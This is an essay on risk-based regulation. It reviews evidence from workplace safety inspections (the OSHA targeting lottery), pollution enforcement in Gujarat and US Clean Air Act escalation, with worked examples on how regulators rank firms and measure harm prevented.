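# Risk-Based Regulation: What Evaluations in Environment, Food, Finance and Education Show, and What They Suggest for Advanced AI

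## What risk-based regulation is and the case for it

Under risk-based regulation, officials decide how much oversight an organisation gets by judging how likely it is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. A plant that handles toxic waste may see an inspector every few months, while a shop that sells wrapped sweets may never see one. The main alternatives, which are older and simpler, are to visit every organisation in turn, pick some at random, or wait for an accident or a complaint. Environmental agencies, food inspectors, financial supervisors, workplace safety bodies and school inspectorates now use some version of the risk-based approach, and legislators have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence.

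### From a risk to an inspection

*Risk-based regulation*, a 2021 chapter from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm, the number of people it would reach and the degree of damage it would do. A hazard is the possible harm, regardless of its probability. A tank of chlorine is the same hazard whether its valves are sound or corroded, but the risk is much greater if they are corroded.

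In the simplest version, a regulator multiplies the likelihood of harm by its severity. Suppose a food regulator estimates, for four businesses, the chance of a food poisoning outbreak in a year and the number of people who would fall ill. All the figures below are invented.

| Business | Chance of an outbreak in a year | People made ill | Score (expected illnesses a year) | Tier | Routine inspection |
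|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich factory | 2% | 500 | 10 | High | Every 6 months |
| Restaurant with a poor record | 10% | 20 | 2 | Medium | Every 18 months |
| Hospital kitchen | 1% | 200 | 2 | Medium | Every 18 months |
| Newsagent selling wrapped sweets | 0.1% | 5 | 0.005 | Low | None |

The restaurant is ten times as likely as the hospital kitchen to cause food poisoning, but the kitchen feeds ten times as many people, so they get the same score. A regulator who thought the same infection would harm patients more than diners would have to add a weight for that, which would raise the kitchen's score. The regulator also chooses the cut-offs between tiers, and any number between 2 and 10 would work for the upper one.

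According to Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, the formulae regulators use follow probability times impact only loosely. Most start from the inherent risk of the business, which depends on what it does and sometimes on where it does it, and then raise or lower the score according to how well the managers seem to control that risk. The England and Wales Environment Agency gave management little weight, whereas Portugal's environmental regulator multiplied the management score by three to give firms a reason to improve. Some regulators sort firms into three bands, like traffic lights, while the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, had fifteen categories. A score can also look more certain than the judgement behind it, because an official who is unsure whether to give a 3 or a 4 records only the number chosen.

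### Four practices under one name

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested in *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that the term may be popular partly because it is ambiguous. It covers at least four practices, and a regulator can adopt one without the others.

A legislature can build risk into the legal standard itself, as British workplace law does. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase already used in mining law. In a 1949 case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that the National Coal Board did not have to shore up every roadway regardless of expense. An employer can therefore comply with the law even if a worker dies, provided it took reasonable measures to prevent the death. By contrast,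 as Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Mobilizing risk*, British food businesses have had an absolute duty for almost 150 years to sell nothing injurious to health.

Yet British food inspectors do choose which businesses to visit by risk. This is targeting, and it doesn't change the law. The newsagent in the table has the same duties as the sandwich factory, and only their chances of being inspected differ.

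Tiers and exemptions go further than targeting inspections, because they change firms' legal duties. A newsagent who sells bad food breaks the law even if no inspector ever comes, but a firm in an exempt tier may do harm without breaking any rule. The OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* recommends that governments require permits only where necessary and let low-risk activities go ahead after a simple declaration or with no formalities. The European Union's AI Act is also tiered, ranging from uses of AI that it prohibits to uses that it leaves unregulated.

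The remaining practice is to make firms legally responsible for finding and controlling their own risks. Officials check a firm's system of control more than its products. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes how Australian financial regulation relies on three "lines of defence": managers who answer for the risks in their part of the business, specialist staff who challenge those managers, and an independent group that confirms each year that the firm has followed its own risk rules and reviews every three years whether those rules are adequate.

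### What a regulator has to decide

Black and Baldwin identified five elements that risk-based frameworks share. The regulator defines the risk by deciding what it wants to protect, such as river quality or depositors' savings. It sets the level of risk it will tolerate. It assesses the organisations it regulates, gives each a category or score, and uses the result to assign inspectors and often to set penalties.

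The tolerable level is the hardest of these to set, because data alone cannot determine it. Coglianese's article gives the example of a regulator who can deal with only one of three problems: a 10 per cent chance of a $100 loss, a 50 per cent chance of a $60 loss, and a 70 per cent chance of a $40 loss that is cheap to reduce. Regulators could each choose a different problem and all fairly call themselves risk-based. One who targets the biggest hazard would pick the $100 loss. One who targets the biggest risk would pick the $60 loss, because its expected loss of $30 is the highest. One who wants the most benefit for the money would pick the $40 loss.

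Any principle for setting priorities puts some problems last. In *Risk-based regulation*, Black (2010) compared the frameworks of eleven regulators in four countries and concluded that the approach requires regulators to take risks themselves, and that politics ultimately decides how much risk they can bear. The public expects protection everywhere, so a regulator that has announced it will pay little attention to a class of firms will struggle to explain this after one of them causes a disaster.

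### Why the approach spread

Regulators have always had too few staff to enforce every rule, so they have had to choose what to enforce, mostly without saying so. Risk scoring turned these choices into a method that a regulator could defend. It also suited the British government in the 1990s, which worried that regulation was holding industry back.

The Hampton Review was the decisive document in the UK. In 2004 the Chancellor of the Exchequer asked Philip Hampton, a businessman, how to reduce the burden of inspections and forms without weakening protection. In *Reducing administrative burdens*, Hampton (2005) counted 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities that together made more than 3 million inspections a year, and argued that much of this effort was misdirected. The Environment Agency, for example, was inspecting one pet cemetery eight times a year. Trading standards officers,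 who check weights, measures and consumer goods for local councils, visited only 60 per cent of high-risk premises in 2002-03 but made more than 70,000 visits to low-risk ones.

Hampton's remedy was for every regulator to use risk assessment in all its activities, under the rule that "no inspection should take place without a reason". He estimated that regulators could cut up to a third of inspections, about a million a year, and wanted them to spend the savings on advice to firms. He expected protection to stay as strong and perhaps to improve. The government accepted all 35 recommendations, according to Brightmine's *Hampton and the regulators*, and a statutory code of 2007 required regulators to set their priorities by risk.

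Regulators adopted risk-based regulation partly on orders from above, but in workplace safety and food safety, the two fields that Demeritt and colleagues studied, political pressure mattered much less than the regulators' own motives. They believed regulation should be proportionate, needed to set priorities, wanted to deflect blame, and imitated the way private companies manage risk. Black and Baldwin reported that some agencies had promoted the system to their staff as protection, on the theory that nobody could criticise an official who had followed the procedures. Regulators also copied each other. Australia's financial regulator built its model from the Canadian and British ones, and Dutch and Indonesian regulators then adapted the Australian version.

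Uptake is still patchy. In the OECD's 2021 survey, only 9 of 39 respondents (38 countries and the EU) had a government-wide strategy on risk and regulation. According to OECD figures published in 2025, more than half of OECD members still do not allow enforcement authorities to base their activities on risk criteria.

### Four regimes

The Environment Agency scored power stations, cement works, larger waste sites and similar installations under a scheme called Operator and Pollution Risk Appraisal, which Hampton cited as best practice. The score depended on the activity, its location, the permitted discharges and the quality of management. A good score brought lower charges and fewer visits.

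In England, local authorities inspect food businesses under the Food Standards Agency's *Food Law Code of Practice (England)* (2025). Officers rate each restaurant, shop or factory under a hygiene scoring system, and the rating determines when the next official check is due.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees banks, insurers and most pension funds, has used risk-based supervision since 1999. Its supervisors assess the risk each firm poses and use that assessment to decide how to intervene. High-risk firms get intensive supervision, usually without formal enforcement action.

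From 2012 to 2020, England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, exempted schools it had judged "outstanding" from routine inspection. It monitored their results and any complaints without visiting, and could inspect them again if these raised concerns.

### The case as six premises

The case for risk-based regulation starts with limited staff. At the time of the Hampton Review, about 17,500 national and local inspection and enforcement staff were responsible for 2.4 million businesses with premises. They could not watch every business closely, and it seems obvious that they should focus on the most dangerous ones. Advocates argue that the same staff will then prevent more harm and that safe firms will lose less time to inspections.

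The promise has had less testing than its popularity suggests. A review of 133 peer-reviewed articles on the subject, which Regulatory Frontlines' *Risk governance and risk-based regulation(5)* summarises, turned up only 21 that examined the approach in practice. For the promise to hold, six things have to be true:

1. Inspecting the riskiest organisations prevents more harm than choosing in some other way.
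2. Risk scores find the riskiest organisations.
3. Regulators can safely leave alone the organisations that score low.
4. The information behind the scores is true.
5. Regulators act on what they learn.
6. Regulators can judge risks one organisation at a time.

The claim about preventing harm matters most, and evidence about a regulator's outputs is easily mistaken for evidence of it. Outputs are what a regulator does or produces, such as inspections, fines and breaches found, while outcomes are the harms themselves, such as injuries, illness, emissions and bank failures. After the Environment Agency began scoring waste sites, its yearly inspections of them fell from 125,000 to 84,000, but that doesn't show whether the sites polluted more or less. Finding more breaches per visit doesn't show that harm fell either, because inspectors who go to the worst firms will find more even if no breach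 is ever corrected.

Hampton's own figures show that counting outputs can mislead. In 2002-03 trading standards officers checked 10 per cent of traders' weights and found 6 per cent of them inaccurate. They checked 22 per cent of alcohol measures and found 2 per cent inaccurate. Hampton calculated that checking 20 per cent of the weights and 5 per cent of the measures would have saved a quarter of a million inspections. At the same error rates, though, officers would have found about 3,900 inaccuracies instead of about 8,500. The share of checks that found a fault would have risen while the number of faults found fell by more than half. Hampton's answer was that most alcohol measures are designed to err in the customer's favour, so a missed error does drinkers little harm. But that argument is about outcomes, which a count of inaccuracies does not measure. Inspecting the firm that threatens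 the most harm also does not always prevent the most harm.

How well risk scores identify the riskiest organisations depends partly on how often the harm occurs. Slips and trips at work are common enough for safety officials to see which industries have them and in what circumstances. Bank failures are rare, so supervisors have few past cases to learn from when they score a bank. Many environmental scores are based on past breaches, which are a fair guide to a firm's risk unless it has just changed its managers or its process.

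Inspecting low scorers less often frees staff for work elsewhere, but it assumes that low scorers are safe to leave alone. The typical failure is the false negative, an organisation judged low risk that turns out to be failing. Suppose a newsagent rated low risk starts making sandwiches in the back room. The score was right when the regulator set it but is now wrong, and it stays wrong because no inspector visits. A regulator who wrongly rates a firm as dangerous finds out at the next inspection and has wasted an afternoon. False negatives stay hidden until somebody falls ill, so a low count of them may mean only that nobody looked. Hampton saw this danger and wanted every programme to keep a small element of random inspection, both to test the scores and to remind firms tempted to break the law that an inspector might still come.

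Much of the information behind the scores comes from the firms, which in England and Ireland often carry out the environmental risk assessment themselves. Firms that look safe can earn lower charges and fewer visits, and the cheapest way to look safe may not be to become safer. Even an honest firm designs its internal controls to protect its own profits and survival, and controls that do this well can still miss what the regulator cares about.

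Identifying a dangerous firm does not by itself make it safer. A high risk score marks a case as urgent but does not show whether the managers need teaching or prosecuting, and Black and Baldwin noted that most regulators had no fixed link between the score and the response. Other work also competes for the same staff. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, spent about 60 per cent of its inspection resources on investigations after accidents. Regulators also need what Black and Baldwin called a political licence, meaning enough government support to confront a firm that may be profitable, popular and, so far, free of accidents.

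Finally, nearly all risk scoring assesses organisations one at a time. This suits restaurants, because a dirty kitchen poisons only its own customers. It works less well for a breach that is trivial in any one firm but common to thousands, or for a group of banks that have all bought the same assets and would all have to sell at once. Each bank might deserve its low score, but assessing them separately would miss the danger created by their similar holdings.

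## How to tell whether targeting prevents harm

To know whether an inspection prevented injuries, a regulator has to compare what happened at the workplace with what would have happened without the inspection. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so every estimate of prevented harm relies on a stand-in, such as other workplaces or the same workplace a year earlier. A bad stand-in can make useless inspections look effective or effective ones look harmful.

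### Comparisons that mislead

Comparing accidents at inspected and uninspected sites is a misleading way to judge risk-based inspections. The regulator visits certain sites because they are dangerous, so they will usually have more accidents than the rest even if every visit does some good. The comparison becomes more misleading as risk scores get better at identifying dangerous sites.

Comparing the same sites before and after a visit avoids this problem but does not separate the effect of the visit from luck. Suppose a factory has four serious injuries in a typical year, though the number varies from one to nine. It is most likely to join a list of the worst sites after a year with nine. The following year's number will probably be closer to four whether or not an inspector calls, so in a before-and-after comparison the visit will appear to have prevented about five injuries. Statisticians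 call this regression to the mean. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) gives the example of a firm that has one bad episode every 20 years and quickly fixes the cause. The firm can still be put on a priority list, but the inspector will find little left to correct.

Regulators often report breaches instead, because they already have the figures. They can raise the number by inspecting where breaches are easy to prove, which may not be where the harm is. Conversable Economist describes the same problem at the US tax authority, which audits many people on low incomes because its computers can easily establish their errors. Ten audits of people with incomes above $10 million might find nothing in nine cases and recover $500,000 in the tenth, so an agency that wanted a high success rate would avoid such audits.

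Breaches can also be a poor guide to injuries. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) examined inspections by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. In follow-up visits, inspectors cited about three-quarters of worksites in one group and two-thirds in another, and sites with higher earlier injury rates were only slightly more likely to be cited.

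### Drawing lots

Choosing sites by lottery removes most of these difficulties. If a regulator lists 1,000 dangerous sites and draws lots to decide which 500 to inspect, the two halves should contain about the same number of careless managers, worn-out machines and firms that have just had an unlucky year. If injuries then differ between the halves by more than chance would explain, the inspections caused the difference. Researchers have run such an experiment on pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat.

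Without random assignment, researchers can sometimes use an outside event as a natural experiment. The usual example in finance is an office move that led many staff to leave a supervisor of American savings banks. The timing of inspections can serve a similar purpose. According to a US Department of Labor review, some studies of OSHA compare firms inspected in March or April with firms inspected in November or December. If inspections work quickly, the firms inspected in spring should have fewer injuries over the whole year. The method misses any effect that takes more than about nine months to appear.

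### Expected harm and preventable harm

Even a regulator with perfect risk scores could send its inspectors to the wrong places. What it needs to know is the preventable harm, meaning the amount that a visit would avert:

preventable harm = harm expected without a visit × share of it that a visit prevents

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 sites and enough staff for 100 inspections. The most dangerous sites are old foundries, where most of the danger comes from the building and the process, which an inspector can do little to change. The next most dangerous are warehouses that have never trained their forklift drivers, a problem an inspector can get fixed in a week. The rest are ordinary workshops.

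| Sites | Number | Injuries expected at each | Share a visit prevents | Injuries a visit averts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries | 100 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Warehouses | 100 | 4 | 25% | 1.0 |
| Workshops | 800 | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |

If the regulator ranks sites by risk, it sends all 100 inspections to the foundries and averts 50 injuries. If it ranks them by preventable harm, it sends them all to the warehouses and averts 100 injuries. Choosing sites at random would, on average, send 10 inspections to foundries, 10 to warehouses and 80 to workshops, and avert 23 injuries (5 + 10 + 8).

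Ranking by risk prevents more than twice as much harm as the lottery. A regulator that tested only those two methods would correctly conclude that its risk scores worked, but it would still be preventing only half the harm it could. Simply comparing inspected and uninspected sites would mislead it further. After the visits, the foundries would average 9.5 injuries each and the uninspected sites about 1.3, which would make inspections appear to cause injuries.

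The order depends entirely on the shares of injuries that visits would prevent. If a visit prevented 10 per cent of injuries at the foundries, the two rankings would tie, and at any higher share the regulator should go to the foundries first. A regulator can count past injuries but has no record of the share that a visit would prevent. Nobody can know that share for any one site, because the site either gets the visit or doesn't. Researchers can estimate it only as an average over groups of similar sites, which again takes something like a lottery.

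### The OSHA lottery

OSHA held such a lottery for years without intending to run an experiment. It has jurisdiction over about 8 million workplaces and, together with state agencies, can visit fewer than 1 per cent of them. Under its Site-Specific Targeting programme, which ran from 1999 to 2014, it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries and put those with the highest injury rates on two lists. The primary list held about 3,500 workplaces and the secondary list about the next 7,000. On the primary list, an average of 12.8 workers in every 100 had an injury in a year that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer, compared with 2.3 for private workplaces overall.

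Many of OSHA's 81 area offices could not inspect every workplace on their lists. Such an office entered the number of inspections it expected to manage, and OSHA's software picked that many workplaces at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used these draws to compare the workplaces picked with those passed over on the same lists. Their data for 2001 to 2010 included about 7,000 picked and 9,000 passed over, counting a workplace again each time it appeared on a new year's list. To avoid choosing a statistical method for the answer it gave, they hid from themselves which workplaces the software had picked, invented 500 false selections, and looked for the method that most reliably found that these had no effect.

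On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep a worker away from work) over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. The researchers valued the injuries prevented by one inspection at about $125,000, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

The lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were visited. By the fourth year after the draw, inspectors under the programme had visited 78 per cent of the workplaces picked and 28 per cent of those passed over, mostly because the latter had come up again on later lists. Johnson and colleagues found a difference of only about 3.5 per cent between all the workplaces picked and all those passed over, with a standard error of 1.7 points. That difference is just large enough to be statistically significant by the usual test. To get the 9 per cent effect of a visit, they adjusted for picked workplaces that were not visited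 and passed-over workplaces that were.

Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports a smaller effect from a stricter calculation, which uses the analysis the researchers registered in advance and adjusts only for workplaces that were picked for inspection but never visited. By this calculation, an inspection cut serious injuries by 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries, over four years, and chance alone would produce a result that large about 7 times in 100. The foundation, which supported the research, called this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". It also noted that the figure is conservative because it does not adjust for visits to workplaces in the comparison group. The true effect is probably larger, but how much larger is uncertain. Even preventing 0.8 injuries would be worth about $43,000, at the researchers' estimate of about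 $53,500 per serious injury, while an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400.

One weakness is that employers reported the injuries themselves. An inspection might frighten a firm into recording fewer injuries, which would make inspections look more effective than they are, or into keeping fuller records, which would make them look less effective. When Johnson and colleagues left out every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, the measured difference grew slightly, from 3.5 to 4.0 per cent. This is consistent with inspections improving record-keeping, which would hide some of their benefit. But the firms best at hiding injuries may never have been cited, so this check doesn't rule out under-reporting.

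An earlier study by the same researchers, of random inspections in California, supports the same conclusion. According to a Department of Labor summary, injuries fell by about 9.5 per cent and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26 per cent, while the firms' sales, payroll and survival did not change.

The experiment that the Department of Labor planned in advance was less informative. Peto and colleagues compared 840 worksites that OSHA had selected for a warning letter and an inspection with 425 that it had not, and found no significant effect on injuries or breaches. The government had cancelled the survey meant to supply the injury figures, and OSHA's public list of firms sent warning letters had included sites in the comparison groups. Above all, the experiment was too small to detect the fall of 3 or 4 per cent in the injury rate that previous studies had led Peto and colleagues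 to expect. They could rule out only a fall of more than 40 per cent. Their result is as consistent with the larger study's finding as with no effect.

### What better targeting would have added

Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have averted with the same number of inspections if it had chosen the workplaces differently. They trained one computer model to predict how many serious injuries each workplace would have without a visit, and another to estimate how many a visit would avert. The models used industry, size, location, past injuries, complaints to OSHA and how promptly the firm paid its bills. They trained the models on a random half of the lottery workplaces, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 250 times with different halves.

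OSHA had ranked workplaces by a single year's injury rate, from two years earlier. Ranking them by injuries over the previous four years would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as the actual programme. Ranking by predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many, and ranking by the estimated effect of a visit 2.2 times as many. That is up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the three researchers' 2024 article in The Regulatory Review.

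Ranking OSHA's workplaces by expected injuries thus did almost as well as ranking them by preventable harm, whereas in the foundry example it did half as well. This may be because the share of injuries a visit prevents did not differ much between OSHA's workplaces, or at least was no lower at the most dangerous ones. If a visit prevented 9 per cent of injuries everywhere, the two rankings would be identical.

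The other possible reason is that the share does differ but nobody can predict it. Johnson and colleagues could check their injury predictions against what later happened, and the predictions accounted for 68 per cent of the variation among workplaces that the software had passed over. They could not check their estimates of a visit's effect in the same way, because nobody can see what happens at one workplace both with and without a visit. They tried both rankings on the lists for 2007 to 2010. Among the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries, those the software picked had 0.8 to 1.0 fewer serious injuries a year, against 0.6 to 0.7 fewer among those with the highest estimated effects. The margins of error are wide enough to cover the difference. Ranking by a noisy estimate of a visit's effect may work no better than ranking by a good prediction of injuries.

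Evidence from outside regulation supports this explanation. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, reanalysed five randomised trials: grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, the people at greatest risk benefited more on average, but the benefit varied widely among people at the same risk. Choosing people by benefit did much better than choosing them by risk if the researchers could estimate the benefit accurately. To get such estimates, they had to give the model part of the outcome in advance, because the information that trials normally collect was not enough in most cases.

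The four-year average captured most of the gain, and a regulator in OSHA's position can explain it to an employer in one sentence. It works partly because it smooths out unlucky years, and probably also because it uses the number of injuries instead of the injury rate. A plant with 1,000 workers and 6 injuries per 100 has 60 injuries a year, while a workshop with 50 workers and twice the rate has 6.

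### What a simulated rule cannot show

OSHA never used any of these targeting rules. Only the 9 per cent comes from an actual lottery, and the doubling of injuries averted is a calculation that builds on it. The result of that calculation has changed with the method. In a 2017 version, Johnson and colleagues reported the same 9 per cent but a gain from better targeting of only 66 per cent. By 2019 they were reporting more than twice as many injuries averted, and the figure in the published article is up to twice as many.

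The biggest gap concerns how firms behave once they know the targeting rule. Employers who expect a visit might make their workplaces safer beforehand, while those who know they won't be inspected might take less care. Johnson and colleagues looked for such reactions by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cut-offs for the inspection lists. Being just above raised the chance of an inspection by about 30 percentage points. Among workplaces that had no visit, those just above the cut-offs had no fewer injuries afterwards than those just below. Reported injury rates also did not cluster just under the cut-offs, as they would if firms were under-reporting injuries to stay off the lists.

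This is less reassuring than it seems. OSHA did not tell firms that they were on a list for inspection until the inspector arrived, and the cut-offs usually changed every year and applied to injury rates from two years before, so firms could hardly respond to the threat. A published rule that ranked workplaces by their four-year injury record would be much easier to anticipate. It might lead more firms to be careful, or to be careless about recording injuries, and we cannot tell which from the OSHA data. Like Hampton, Conversable Economist would keep some randomness in the selection, which would also let the agency go on measuring whether its inspections work.

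The simulation also holds the number of inspections constant, but not their cost. An OSHA inspection can take three hours or four weeks, depending largely on the size of the site, so a rule that favours big plants would need more inspectors' time. The simulation also counts only injuries at the workplaces that inspectors visit, but a separate study, *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017), found that injury rates fell by 2.2 per cent at other sites of the same company after an inspection, with no significant effect on neighbouring firms.

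Finally, every workplace in the lottery was already on a list of dangerous ones. The results show that inspecting some of them prevents injuries, and suggest which to inspect first. They don't show how many injuries the same inspectors would have prevented at ordinary workplaces, so even this study doesn't directly compare targeting dangerous workplaces with choosing at random from all workplaces. OSHA could test this directly by randomly assigning a new targeting rule to some of its area offices and comparing injuries in districts with and without the rule, including at workplaces nobody inspected.

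### Weaker evidence

Most other evidence is further from such a test. Cochrane, best known for reviewing medical research, published a review of workplace safety enforcement in 2013. The review covered 23 studies, only two of them randomised trials. It concluded that inspections do not reduce injuries in the short term but do in the long term, by an uncertain amount, and it rated the evidence as low or very low in quality. The review mainly examines whether inspections work, which targeting assumes, and contains much less evidence on which workplaces to inspect.

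Comparisons between countries address the risk-based approach as a whole, but they cannot separate its effect from that of other national differences. In a 2018 article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, Florentin Blanc compared workplace safety in Britain, France and Germany. Britain, which relies more on risk to direct its inspectors, had a lower rate of fatal accidents than the other two and made fewer inspections for its size than Germany. This is a good argument against assuming that more inspections always improve safety. But the comparison covers only three countries, which also differ in their industries, laws, accident insurance and methods of recording injuries. Britain may also inspect less because its workplaces are already safer.

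Blanc's doctoral thesis at Leiden, *From Chasing Violations to Managing Risks* (2016), argues more broadly that inspectors should aim to reduce risk instead of counting violations. It relies mostly on history, case studies and comparisons of this kind. These help explain how inspectorates work and why some find it hard to change, but none of them has a comparison group like the one in the OSHA lottery, made up of equally dangerous workplaces that inspectors left out by chance.

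## Targeted inspections and pollution

The OSHA lottery did not allow a comparison of targeted inspections with random ones across a whole industry. An experiment with factories in western India comes closer. The researchers also measured the pollution themselves instead of relying on the firms' records.

### Random visits in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat sets strict limits on industrial pollution, and its Pollution Control Board can close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. But the board has too few inspectors. In the year before the experiment, it visited the average plant in the study about 1.2 times, and about 40 per cent of the plants less often than the rules required. Officials decided which plants to inspect. That discretion lets them pursue the worst polluters, but it also leaves room for favours and bribes.

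Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested what extra inspections achieve when officials cannot choose the plants. According to an account with the same title by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, the sample was 960 high-polluting plants in three districts, nearly half of which made textiles. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of them to the treatment group. Each of these was due an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, on top of any visits officials chose to make. The other plants got only the visits that officials chose.

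Inspections more than doubled, but pollution hardly changed. At the end of the experiment, a survey team took its own air and water readings, which the researchers did not pass to the board. Duflo and colleagues report in their supplement that, among plants untouched by a separate experiment on private pollution auditors, the share of readings within the legal limit was about 61 per cent without the extra visits and about 4 points higher with them. Chance alone would produce a difference that large nearly one time in ten. The extra visits had no detectable effect on the share of readings below twice or five times the limit. The few plants that cleaned up had therefore probably been just over the limit, and the worst polluters probably did not change.

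Treated plants were also twice as likely to be cited for violations, but no more likely to be penalised. The extra inspections would have looked like a great success if judged by citations.

Duflo and colleagues propose poor targeting as the explanation. The board rarely punishes a modest breach, but it pursues extreme polluters, sometimes for months. In one case from its files, the board inspected a plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close in January. The plant installed equipment, inspectors returned twice, and the board ordered it to close again in May. The plant then changed its production process, and the board let it reopen in June. Random visits found fewer extreme polluters than officials found when they chose which plants to visit, so fewer visits led to anything that a factory owner would fear.

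Another possible explanation is that extra inspections do little good wherever they go. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a third group of plants, in which officials chose where the extra inspections went. They had no such group, so they used a mathematical model instead.

### Why a chosen inspection might do more

The model rests on a plant's decision about whether to run its pollution controls. Filters and maintenance cost money, while leaving the controls off risks a penalty. A plant runs them if

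cost of running the controls < inspections expected × penalty avoided at each inspection

Suppose pollution controls cost $3,000 a year to run (all figures here are invented). At a very dirty dyeworks, running them reduces the likely penalty from an inspection by $4,000, so one expected visit a year is enough to persuade the owner. At a plant slightly over the limit, running them reduces the penalty by only $500, so inspectors would have to visit more than six times a year. Visiting the dyeworks also prevents more pollution, because the same controls remove more from a dirtier plant.

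Once the dyeworks is running its controls, further visits there achieve nothing. Those visits might have persuaded a moderately dirty plant to run its own controls, if they are cheap to run. The regulator in the model therefore tries to maximise the pollution that its visits remove, which is the preventable harm, rather than simply ranking plants by how dirty they are.

Duflo and colleagues estimated the penalties from the board's files, which document its inspections, warnings and closure orders and much of what plants did in response. Because the lottery assigned extra visits regardless of how dirty a plant was, they could also estimate how plants respond to inspections. They concluded that the board heavily targets the plants it expects to be dirtiest. Those plants might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants could expect less than one. The inspections the board assigned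 caused three times more abatement (reduction in pollution) than the same number assigned at random would have.

The small gain in compliance and the finding that random visits turned up fewer extreme violators are measurements, but the threefold advantage comes from a simulation. The simulation assumes that plants know roughly how often inspectors will come and weigh that against their costs, and that the board is trying to reduce pollution. The threefold figure is also an average, so if the board had already visited its dirtiest plants ten times, an eleventh visit of its own choosing might have done much less than the first.

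Some direct evidence suggests that officials knew which plants to inspect. In the year after the survey, the board chose to visit the plants in the comparison group that the survey had found to be dirty more often than the others, although it had never seen the survey. Plants at five or more times the pollution limit got about 0.7 more visits than plants within it, which averaged 1.4. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for the board's own latest readings, so officials must have had some other source, perhaps complaints or local knowledge.

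Even so, the regulator knew very little. The model splits the differences in pollution between plants into a part that the regulator can see and a part that it can't. After allowing for region and a few other features, the visible part accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation. In simulations with 900 hypothetical plants, a regulator that could see little did best by concentrating its inspections on the few plants that looked dirtiest. A regulator that could see more did better by spreading its visits to moderately dirty plants, because it could be more confident that they would respond. A regulator that sends nearly all its inspectors to a handful of firms may therefore be making the best of poor information, so the concentration isn't evidence that its risk scores are good. Duflo and colleagues also estimated, again by simulation, that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

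### Heavier penalties for repeat offenders

Plants in the Gujarat model respond to an inspection only because a penalty may follow. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states that enforce the Clean Air Act make both inspections and penalties depend on a plant's record. Regulators class a plant with an unresolved violation as a regular violator, and one with especially serious or repeated violations as a "high priority violator". A high priority violator can leave that status only by resolving all its outstanding violations.

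*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated the value of this escalation using records from about 108,000 plants between 2007 and 2013. The table gives averages from a 2019 draft of the article.

| Status of plant | Chance of inspection in a quarter | Average fine in a quarter | Chance of a new violation in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
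| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

These measurements do not show that escalation works. High-priority violators may pay more because their breaches are worse, and inspectors who visit more often will find more breaches.

The reasons for escalating are easier to see in a two-period example from the appendix by Blundell and colleagues. Inspectors find a violation at a plant in period 1. The plant can then pay for an investment that will probably fix it by period 2. Whether or not it invests, a new violation may occur in period 2. The regulator wants the plant to invest but dislikes imposing fines, which can cost it political support or drive a plant out of business. It has three ways of setting them:

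- It can charge a fixed fine for each outstanding violation in each period. The plant then pays in period 1 before it has had a chance to fix anything, so that part of the fine does nothing to encourage investment.
- It can fine the plant only if two violations are outstanding. That spares the plant in period 1 and still gives it a reason to invest. But a plant that invests may be unlucky, because the repair may fail and a new violation may occur.
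- It can fine the plant in period 2 only if it had a violation in period 1 and did not invest. A plant that invests never pays.

Suppose that the investment costs $100,000 and has an 80 per cent chance of fixing the problem, and that the chance of a new violation is 25 per cent. The table shows the smallest fine that would make the investment worthwhile, and what a plant that invests should still expect to pay.

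| Policy | Smallest fine that works | Fines a plant that invests can expect to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for each violation | $125,000 each | $181,250 |
| Fine only for two violations | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Fine only for failing to invest | $100,000 | $0 |

All three policies produce the same investment, but the regulator collects no money under the last one. That policy works only if the regulator keeps track of what the plant did earlier, which the EPA's categories allow it to do.

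Real plants have different costs, which the regulator can't see. Blundell and colleagues inferred these costs from the point at which plants chose to invest, given the fines and inspections they faced. They then simulated a system in which all violators in the same industry, region and class of seriousness paid the same fine, whatever their record. With total fines held constant, damage from air pollution rose by 164 per cent. Keeping the damage constant required fines to rise by 519 per cent.

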